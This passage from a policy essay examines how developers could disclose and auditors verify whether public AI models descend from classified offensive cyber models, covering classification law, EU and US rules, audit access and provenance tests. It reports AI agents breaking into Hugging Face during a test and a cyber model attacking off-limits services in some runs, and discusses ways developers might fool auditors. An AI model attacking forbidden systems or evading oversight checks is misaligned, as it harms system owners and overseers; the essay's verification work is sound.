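The people who judge a developer's safety case can't properly assess the public model if the developer hides an offensive ancestor from them. But the developer may not be free to publish everything about that ancestor, because the government can classify facts about it. Safety cases most often need to include how the public model descends from the relative, which is usually less sensitive than what the relative can do.

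### Four separate disclosures

A developer can disclose that a classified relative exists, how the public model descends from it, what the relative was trained for, and how it scored on tests. Some of these facts would help an adversary more than others.

The existence of a relative is often already public. Anthropic itself announced Claude Gov, and the Pentagon has named many of its AI suppliers. But a relative's existence can be secret if an agency doesn't want anyone to know it has that kind of programme.

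The purpose of the training is usually more sensitive. If a country learned that an agency had trained a model to attack one brand of industrial controller, it would know which of its power stations to protect first. Test results can be even more sensitive, because the country would learn from a low score which systems the model can't yet break into.

Disclosing a model's lineage reveals much less about operations. If a developer announces that it trained its public model from a checkpoint saved before any government work began, an adversary learns nothing about what the government did afterwards.

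The table lists what reviewers of a public model's safety case need to know. These reviewers may include a regulator or a cleared tester, so the developer needn't publish all of it.

| Relation to the classified relative | Descent | Training purpose | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, different safeguards | Needed | Needed, because both have had the same training | Needed, because they are results for the public model too |
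| Siblings from one base | Needed, to confirm that nothing came back | Not needed | Useful for an inability argument against someone who can retrain the model |
| Onward training from the offensive weights | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Distillation from an offensive teacher | Needed | Needed | Needed in broad terms |
| Merging | Needed, including the share used | Needed | Needed |
| Reused data, environments or graders | Needed, item by item | Needed for the reused items only | Not needed |

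The table has no column for existence because a developer that reports descent from a relative also admits that the relative exists. If the relative is a sibling, the developer can avoid this admission by listing everything that went into the public model and stating that nothing came from a restricted programme. A developer with no such programme could truthfully say the same.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Cyber

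OpenAI's unclassified cyber model shows how much a developer can disclose about a specialised relative. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits set by researchers. Its parent is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI has also said that its Cyber models' training is meant to improve specialised skills and reduce refusals on some tasks that serve both attackers and defenders (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

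The published results cover both behaviour and skill. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test task. OpenAI then built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that OpenAI observed no violations once it added the instructions.

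Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. According to Shao, that was more than five times as many Linux exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are also evidence about Astra, because GPT-6 Cyber shows what further training can get out of it. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", so fewer refusals alone don't explain its advantage. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past fully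 hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. Tests of Astra's resistance to retraining should therefore concentrate on long operations, since short exercises might miss most of what the extra training adds.

OpenAI could disclose this much partly because Astra's safety case doesn't depend on Astra being bad at hacking. Astra was the company's first model rated Critical (OpenAI, 2026), the highest cyber rating in its safety framework, and GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating. A company that claimed its public model couldn't hack would find it more awkward to announce a specialist built from that model.

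OpenAI also described GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards. Users must meet extra identity and account security requirements, the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work, and OpenAI monitors for rule-breaking. At first, only selected customers in Daybreak Red could use the model. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities, and Red is its tier for work such as simulated attacks.

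OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes much less space to lineage than to test results. Its chapter on data and training takes up about one page of more than 70. Riley's description of GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra does not specify whether Cyber's training began from Astra's released weights or from an earlier checkpoint.

A disclosure should also cover what flows back from a specialist programme to the general models, since users can't learn this from the name of the specialist's parent. In late October, OpenAI began telling members of Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Users objected, and Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then said customers could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

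Anthropic disclosed much less about Claude Gov, giving neither test results nor the starting checkpoint.

### How classification can reach weights and test results

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out how US officials classify national security information, though a later president can amend or replace it. The order doesn't mention AI models, but it defines "information" and "document" without regard to physical form, so a file of weights could qualify as either.

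Under the order, an official can classify information for the first time only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military operations, intelligence methods, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

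A commercial base checkpoint would usually fail the ownership test because the company made it for its own use, and giving a copy to an agency doesn't change that. An offensive fine-tune made under a government contract could pass the test, even if the company trained it only on public software flaws, because the company produced the weights for the government and they embody a capability.

Training a model on classified files brings in a different rule, derivative classification. It applies to anyone "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified, and the new material must carry the source's markings. If a model trained on intelligence reports can reproduce an informant's name, its weights plainly contain classified information in a new form. It is much less clear whether they do when the model has learned only how such reports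 are laid out.

The classification rules for documents also fit model weights badly. The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, so that they can release the rest. Nobody can mark weights this way, because one secret may be spread over millions of them. The cautious choice is to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive report in its training data.

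A consumer model built on classified weights would be hard to release lawfully. It might still contain classified information, and letting engineers without clearances handle the file could be an unauthorised disclosure. The company would need the agency to decide that the model contained no classified information, or that any it did contain could be declassified. This is another practical reason to doubt that a consumer model descends from a classified fine-tune. The obstacle is smaller if the agency has classified only its operations and test results, not the weights.

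An agency could classify its own model's score on a public benchmark if the score revealed a capability. But if the developer runs the same benchmark on its public model, at its own expense and for its own purposes, the government hasn't produced that result and would normally have no ground to classify it. The developer can therefore often publish test results for its public model even when it can't publish comparable results for the classified one.

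Several rules make disclosure harder. Facts that are harmless separately can be classified together if the combination reveals a sensitive connection. For instance, the public may know that two models share a base and that a certain unit bought one of them, while a document linking the unit's missions to the shared base is secret. A leak doesn't declassify anything, so press reports about the NSA's use of Mythos don't by themselves allow Anthropic to confirm them. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is classified.

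Other rules help a developer that wants to disclose. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They shouldn't classify something if they have significant doubt about the need to. When only a small part of a document is secret, Obama's order requires officials, whenever practicable, to put that part in a classified addendum or to prepare a version that more people can read. A public lineage statement with a classified annex would fit this rule well.

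Developers can also dispute a classification, because anyone authorised to hold the information, including people outside the agency, can challenge its status and appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. A contractor that produces material it thinks may need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The agency's classification guide, which specifies the facts about a subject that staff must protect, will probably determine what a developer can disclose about a particular model. Guides can be secret too, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is required to stay silent about its model's ancestry or chooses to.

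### The EU's exclusion for military systems

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act, the law covers such a system if someone uses it for civilian or law-enforcement purposes, even temporarily. It also covers systems sold for both military and civilian use. Having a military ancestor therefore doesn't exempt a consumer product in the EU from the Act, but the Act doesn't give regulators authority over the ancestor while its use remains exclusively military.

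The Act places additional duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety commitments, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), include sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release.

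The report must cover much of what a lineage record would. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the code, requires the report to describe the model's training method and data, and how these differ from those of the company's other models on the market. The report must also describe the versions of the model that are on sale or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ.

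The developer's report could have to cover a classified relative. Under the code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes or given different safeguards, so an offensive fine-tune of a consumer model might count as another version of it. The developer could reply that the military version belongs to an excluded system and that the report needs to cover only the versions that affect risk in the EU. I think that reply is reasonable for a sibling but weak for an ancestor, because the report must describe how the consumer model "has been developed", and that includes the ancestor's training.

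Even then, the AI Office might not see the relevant facts. The report must be complete unless national security laws that bind the company require redactions, and the code doesn't limit this exception to European laws. An American developer could therefore black out a paragraph that US law forbids it to share. The measure that allows such redactions doesn't require the company to say what kind of fact it removed.

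The public gets less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their reports only when publication is needed to reduce risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

### Relying on a similar model that is already safe

The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer rely on earlier work instead of assessing every model from scratch. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may be able to rely on the comparison.

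The older or better-tested model is called the safe reference model. It must have gone on sale before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions: the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, and there is no known difference or other reasonable ground to expect materially greater risk. A model that meets all three doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk.

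A model with an offensive ancestor could meet the benchmark condition, because suppressed skill may not show up on a quick test. Suppose a company sells model A, which has passed a full assessment, and then builds model B on an offensive fine-tune of A. If B scores the same as A on the quick cyber benchmarks after public training, it would meet the condition, even though a little retraining might make it far more dangerous than A.

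The condition about other reasonable grounds should prevent this. If the company knows that B had offensive training, it has an obvious reason to expect a hidden difference, and it should have to retrain both models to show that none exists. The code also requires a wide safety margin where the developer lacks information. However, neither the July 2025 text by Samwald and colleagues nor the online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu names training history among the differences to check. The July text's examples include architecture, capabilities and safeguards, while the online edition has a shorter list without architecture.

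The rule also assumes that a company knows enough about every model it developed. This is usually sensible, but it may be wrong for classified work. If only a few cleared engineers know how the company trained the offensive version, the staff who write the EU report could honestly state that they know of no relevant difference. A company that does classified work should therefore have someone with access to both programmes sign the comparison. If a government made the modifications, the assumption doesn't apply, because the company didn't develop that version.

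### State laws in the United States

As enacted, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't list lineage as a separate item, so a developer could meet the listed requirements without naming the checkpoint the model was built from.

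The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the developer doesn't have to assess an agency's lawful use of an offensive model. The exclusion doesn't cover a criminal's use of a consumer model descended from the offensive one. But the definition includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so it may miss attacks by a criminal who directs the model at each step.

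The law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. A reader might therefore learn that a company had removed something for national security reasons, which is more than the EU code guarantees. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

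New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach as amended and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state can make a company publish classified information, because federal law overrides state law.

Federal action could also displace the state laws more broadly. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws and courts can strike them down. A safety case therefore shouldn't depend on a disclosure that only one state requires.

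### A sample lineage statement

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a short account of a model's lineage, but a developer could do so voluntarily. The following example is for an invented model, Calder 7, which shares a base model with versions made for government customers.

> **Lineage statement for Calder 7.** We trained Calder 7 from C7-base, a checkpoint we saved on 4 March and had trained from random starting weights. Calder 6 wrote some of the training data, and a grading model built from C7-base scored some of the answers. Both of those models have their own lineage statements. No weights, outputs, scores, training data or practice environments from a classified or restricted programme went into Calder 7 or any model named here. The training included exercises that rewarded working exploits. We wrote these exercises for defensive testing. We also supply government customers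 with versions trained from C7-base, and we do not publish their training or results. We have published fingerprints of both the released weights and the full training record. The reviewer named below has read that record, including any classified parts. If an update makes any of this untrue, we will publish a new statement before releasing it.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so the company can't later rewrite its training record and pass it off as the original.

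The statement covers restricted programmes and attack training separately because a reassuring answer about one can hide a problem with the other. Without the paragraph on attack training, a company could use its own exercises to teach its consumer model to write exploits and still appear to have kept the model away from offensive work. The skills that training rewards matter more than how the training is labelled. GPT-6 Cyber was trained for authorised research, but many of the same skills would be useful to an attacker.

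The paragraph on other models is meant to detect distillation. It works only if each of those models also has a lineage statement going back to random starting weights. Otherwise the company could pass material from a classified model to Calder 6 and from there to Calder 7.

### Would the statement help adversaries?

The sample confirms that the government versions share a base with Calder 7, so an adversary could practise attacks on the public model. Adversaries probably suspect a shared base already, but confirmation could persuade them to spend more looking for weaknesses the models share.

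If that link is classified, the company can leave out the paragraph on restricted versions. The rest of the statement still describes Calder 7's own ancestry, which is what its safety case needs. The statement also omits missions, targets and scores, and I would leave them out even when the results seem reassuring. If the company announced that no secret test contradicted its claim that Calder 7 can't attack power stations, it might reveal that the government's version can't either.

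Silence is harder to deal with. A developer whose model does contain material from a restricted programme can't truthfully publish the paragraph that denies it, so leaving the paragraph out becomes a clue. Suppose one developer in ten is in this position, and 5% of the others leave the paragraph out for commercial reasons. The chance that a silent developer has something to hide is then

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

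If half of the others stay silent, the chance falls to about 18%. So the clue is strongest when disclosure is common, which is also when the statements are most useful to customers.

An agency can keep its supplier's silence from exposing a link to a classified programme by forbidding the supplier to reuse anything from that programme. The supplier can then truthfully deny that its consumer model inherited anything from the programme, and adversaries learn nothing from the denial. If the agency allows reuse, silence may expose the connection, but this is also when users have the strongest reason to want to know, because the product they use has inherited something from secret work. The risk of exposure is therefore a good reason not to publish the purpose and results of classified training, but a much weaker reason not to publish whether a consumer model descends from it.

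### Does it say enough to check?

The opposite objection, that customers can't check whether any of the statement is true, is more damaging. The fingerprints don't help much, because they can show that a file hasn't changed since the company published them, but not how the company trained the model. If the weights aren't public, outsiders can't even compute the released model's fingerprint.

More detail wouldn't solve this, because a company willing to lie about the starting checkpoint could also invent a hundred pages of training history. A longer document would also give adversaries more to study.

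The statement's specific claims make a lie riskier. An engineer who worked on the model would know whether C7-base came from a classified branch, whereas nobody could easily contradict a promise that the company "takes safety seriously". A false denial might also break California's ban on misleading statements, if it concerned a catastrophic risk the law covers. And if an investigator later obtained the training record, the fingerprint would show whether it matched the one the company had at release.

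These protections mostly work after something has gone wrong. A customer choosing a model would still have to trust the company or the reviewer who read the full record. The reviewer's name is therefore the most valuable detail in the statement, if the reviewer is independent and saw the classified work as well as the public training.

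## What outside auditors can establish

The value of a lineage statement depends on what the reviewer who signed it has examined. Reviewers can't certify a model's ancestry just by chatting with it, and reading its training records may tell them exactly where it came from but not whether its safeguards work. Very few people outside the developer could examine both a public model and its classified relative, and most of those in the United States work for the government that uses the relative.

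### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several types of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model, and grey-box access adds some of these. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development, such as its code, training data and internal test results. The paper calls for auditors to publish which access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

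A classified relative adds another kind of access. The table matches each kind to the parts of a safety case it can test.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with classifiers on or off | Whether the model shows a dangerous skill, and whether the safeguards stop someone who can only prompt it | Skill that appears only after retraining or with a secret prompt |
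| Fine-tuning | Elicitation: how much skill a little retraining brings out | Whether that skill came from an offensive ancestor |
| Weights | Elicitation by every known method, and so the risk from a thief | How training produced the weights |
| Training records | Descent, and whether the developer tested for everything it trained | Whether the records are complete |
| The classified relative | Whether the list of dangerous uses is complete, whether the tests predict real attacks, and what the shared base can do after expert attack training | Whether the public safeguards work |

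An auditor who has the training records but not the weights can't confirm that the records describe the model on sale, so auditors need both to check the model's lineage.

### What the public model can show by itself

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, because the outputs come from the actual system and show how it would behave in practice. If prompting alone brings out a dangerous hacking skill, the inability argument fails, whatever the model's ancestry. A clean result is weaker evidence because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of prompts can't rule out a failure, and a developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem.

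An auditor can search for dormant skills by fine-tuning the model, but can only tell whether they come from an offensive ancestor by comparing the model with a matched control. Training the control requires the earlier checkpoint, so the developer would have to train it and let the auditor fine-tune both models. An older product from the same company would be a poor substitute because it differs from the new one in many other ways.

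Auditors can answer some questions only with access to the classified offensive model. A cleared auditor could test the public model with the prompts and tools that work best on the offensive one. With access to both sets of weights, the auditor could also look for the traces that narrow training sometimes leaves in a model's activations.

An auditor without a clearance could still write tests for the classified relative. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and submit them to be run on the real model and data. An agency's staff could run an auditor's tests on the classified relative in the same way and release only the results both sides had agreed to publish. The auditor would have to trust the staff to run the tests on the right model.

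### Testing whether one model descends from another

Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether one model descends from another, mostly to catch companies that copy someone else's model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that requires only prompting the models. The tester sends the same varied prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child, and a set of control models that are not the child's parents. If the child's outputs agree more closely with the suspected parent's than with the controls', that suggests descent. On a collection of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were real parents and children, and it found 80% to 90% of the real pairs.

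These error rates wouldn't carry over to an offensive relative. A public model will agree with its offensive sibling more than with unrelated models, because both come from the same base, so a test that uses unrelated models as controls could mistake a sibling for a descendant. The controls would have to be other models from that base.

A second test needs both models' weights. Shuffling the computing units within a layer of a neural network doesn't change what the network does, so their order is arbitrary. If two models started from different random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, measure how well the units match in their original order and after many random shuffles. Independent models have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better in the original order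 than in all of 999 shuffles. The method correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models, and it still works after long fine-tuning. A variant works even when someone has deliberately disguised the relationship, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

This test checks whether two models are related, which the developer may already have conceded. Sibling models share their starting weights, so the test would find them related, just as it would a parent and child.

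A cleared auditor with three sets of weights could distinguish these cases. In the earlier notation, the base model is B and the offensive fine-tune is B + G. Call the public model X. The auditor subtracts B from X to get everything that changed on the way to the public model, and calculates how much of G that change contains:

overlap = ((X − B) · G) / (G · G),

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the public model is B + G + P′, the overlap is 1 plus or minus whatever later training contributed in the direction of G. If the developer merged in a share λ of G, the overlap is about λ. For a sibling it is near zero, provided that public and offensive training changed the weights in unrelated ways.

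Two models trained separately from the same base may still overlap in how their weights changed, since the training of both probably involved a lot of programming. The auditor would therefore need to calibrate the overlap measure on siblings with known histories. Distillation is harder to detect, because imitating a teacher from the same base moves the student only partly towards it, and the overlap might be no larger than an ordinary sibling's. A dishonest developer could also shuffle a model's units so that subtracting the base's weights gives a meaningless result, but an auditor could find the shuffle by matching the units first.

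### A test based on the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more promising test. Language models tend to memorize data from late in training better than data from early on. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, a model descended from that training should assign slightly higher probability to the later items. The shuffled order has no effect on an unrelated model, so any correlation there would be due to chance. In an experiment on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the probability of getting such a correlation by chance was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

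The test could distinguish a descendant from a sibling if applied to the offensive stage, because the sibling never saw the offensive data. Suppose the agency trained on 10,000 items in random order. If only chance were at work, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.01. A correlation of 0.05 would then be five standard errors from zero, which happens by chance less than once in a million tries.

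A positive result would be very strong evidence, but a negative result would be weaker because months of public training could erase traces of the order. The test also suits training on a fixed set of texts better than reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own material.

The test normally requires the training data, which an agency won't hand over. But the paper that introduced the test suggests running it on a subset whose order the developer is willing to disclose, such as the Wikipedia articles. An agency could plan for this by scattering a few thousand harmless public documents through its classified training data in random order, then disclosing only that order. An auditor without a clearance could then test whether any later public model descends from the classified one. The agency would have to admit that the classified model exists, and it can't do this for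 models it has already trained.

### How deep audits go at present

Auditors rarely get enough access for such tests on commercial models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks prompting several versions of a model and can turn off its classifiers, but they largely accept the company's account of its training without checking it. At the second, they spend months on the audit, see samples of the training logs and data, and check that the model they examined is the one on sale.

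At the third level, the lead auditor stays for years, may examine any model or decision, and receives a cryptographic "proof of training". The fourth adds hardware inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, so that auditors can detect a company actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by mid-2026 and thought the third might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

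They also want auditors to examine both the main product and versions made for particular customers, such as government agencies, which may have different guardrails. At the first level, though, auditors have only the developer's word that a model has no offensive ancestry. A second-level audit could catch careless mistakes in the lineage record, but reliably catching a lie would take a third-level audit.

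Even the third level is incomplete when the relative is classified, because a company can open its own systems to an auditor but not an agency's. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking a company's use of computing power for undisclosed training runs, but this wouldn't reveal an offensive fine-tune trained in a government data centre. The auditor's best chance would be to notice when weights or data from the agency entered the public model's training.

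### The American testing framework

The US government set up its own pre-release testing in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences.

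A developer can decline to share its model, but it can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The White House finished the voluntary part of the framework by its August deadline and kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. An official replied that the government doesn't have to publicize something just because it is unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds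 are or who the trusted partners are.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government sent the group 132 pages in September. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the situation as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

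Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the company keeps private. The government would store the models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them and involve officials from several agencies in the review. It also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

Two of these choices limit what the reviewers could learn about lineage. Because the framework excludes open models, reviewers wouldn't examine an openly published descendant of an offensive model. Reviewers could use a nearly finished model to test how the product will behave, but they would need earlier checkpoints to trace its descent. Neither the order nor the leaked accounts mention a model's training history.

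### Who could see both models

A private auditor could in principle examine a classified relative. Obama's order on classified information requires the auditor to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The agency decides who has that need, so it can largely choose its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favour them, and it would make sense to apply the same restriction to agencies.

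The Commerce Department's testing centre is another candidate, and its staff judged Fable 5's safeguards to be strong. It was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI models and coordinates with the intelligence agencies. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April the centre and the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, while the government's civilian cybersecurity agency did not.

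The centre has since lost some of its independence. In May the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order gave the classified work to the NSA. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre assessed at least one Chinese model after that. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

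The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience testing public models than almost anyone, but it can see American secrets only if the US government agrees to share them. Axios' sources didn't know whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The institute's access to public models isn't guaranteed either, since Anthropic reportedly left it out of testing Mythos 5.1.

That leaves the NSA, whose deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model.

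### Can an agency vouch for a model it uses?

The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. If it also certified Mythos' public relatives, it would be judging products from a supplier it depends on. It might approve them too readily to keep that supplier in business. It might also withhold a technique that works on the public model, because the developer's fix could make the agency's own version less useful. Or it might exaggerate the public models' danger to keep a useful tool out of its adversaries' hands.

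There is no public evidence that the NSA has misjudged a model for any of these reasons, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. The public learned from Senator Warner's remark at a hearing that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems. A US official later confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities, but the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

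Even a moderate bias would make an approval much less informative. Suppose one public model in ten descends from an offensive one. If a careful verifier wrongly approves 5% of those descendants and correctly approves all the other models, the risk that an approved model has an offensive ancestor is about 0.6%. That risk rises to about 5% if a biased verifier approves half of the descendants.

The usual reply is that nobody else can do the job. Senator Ted Budd wants the Commerce centre to keep publishing, but his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. The usual reply is persuasive for tests of what a model can do, because a weak tester would miss hidden skills.

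The argument is much less persuasive for checking lineage. Comparing file fingerprints and reading training logs requires a clearance and some engineering knowledge, but not skill at breaking into networks. The government could therefore have the NSA supply attack exercises and its knowledge of the classified relative's abilities, and have someone who doesn't answer to the NSA's director, such as a cleared team at a national laboratory, check the lineage.

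### The nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic has already worked with a government agency on tests that the company couldn't fully see. Starting in 2024, it made Claude, a commercial model, available in a top-secret environment to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested whether Claude could help someone build a weapon, using questions that drew on secret knowledge.

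The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy the company's engineers could work with. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and build a classifier. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. The company announced the work in August 2025.

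The arrangement worked because the public model could be taken to where the secrets were kept. The specialists didn't have to take their questions out of the building, and the engineers got enough information to improve the product. A lineage check could work the same way if the developer took its public weights and training records to the agency's secure site, where the classified relative could stay.

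The NNSA tested what Claude could do, which a tester can find out by asking it questions, whereas a model's descent is a fact about its past. The NNSA also had no known offensive version of Claude to protect, so it had less reason than the NSA might have to slant its findings. Even so, outsiders can't examine the secret questions or judge how thorough the tests were.

### A yes-or-no attestation

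The government could address descent by publishing a single word. This example uses Calder 7, the invented public model from the sample lineage statement. Calder 7 started from a checkpoint called C7-base.

1. On 5 March the developer publishes the hash of C7-base.
2. On 1 April a government team copies C7-base and starts secret offensive training.
3. In May the developer starts public training from C7-base. It regularly saves a checkpoint, along with the data, settings and random numbers that produced it.
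4. Before release, a cleared verifier recomputes the hash of C7-base and confirms from the agency's records that the secret training began after 5 March. The verifier then reruns parts of the public training to see whether each saved checkpoint leads to the next.
5. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint matches the weights on sale, and publishes yes or no.

With a standard 256-bit hash, finding a different file that produces the same code would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far beyond any computer. The developer therefore can't later pass off the offensive model as C7-base. A file that existed on 5 March also can't contain the results of training that began on 1 April.

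The verifier needs the reruns, not just the hash, to show that public training actually started from C7-base, and has to choose which segments to rerun carefully. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the developer secretly switched to the offensive weights during one of them. Rerunning 100 segments at random would catch the switch only 10% of the time. But the switch would probably cause an unusually large jump in the weights, so the verifier should rerun the first segment and the segments with the biggest jumps. Proof-of-learning, a scheme Hengrui Jia and colleagues described in 2021, also checks the largest updates first.

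If the developer instead spread the deception over 200 segments, 20 random reruns would miss it only about 1% of the time. But reruns on different chips never match perfectly, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a patient developer could try to hide changes within that tolerance.

Most of this work doesn't require a clearance, because the government doesn't treat C7-base or the public training as secret. A private auditor could do the reruns under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and a cleared official would only need to confirm when the secret training began. The public would then depend much less on the word of an agency with a conflict of interest.

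The parties should agree on the question in advance and commit to publishing the answer either way. Without that commitment, an agency might suppress a "no", because it would reveal that the public model may have inherited something from secret work. Extra questions also reveal more than they seem to, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

### What the attestation misses

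The verifier could truthfully answer yes even if Calder 7 had trained for months on the offensive model's answers. The starting checkpoint would be right, and every rerun would match, because the recorded data would include those answers. The same would be true if the developer had reused the agency's attack transcripts, practice environments or grading models.

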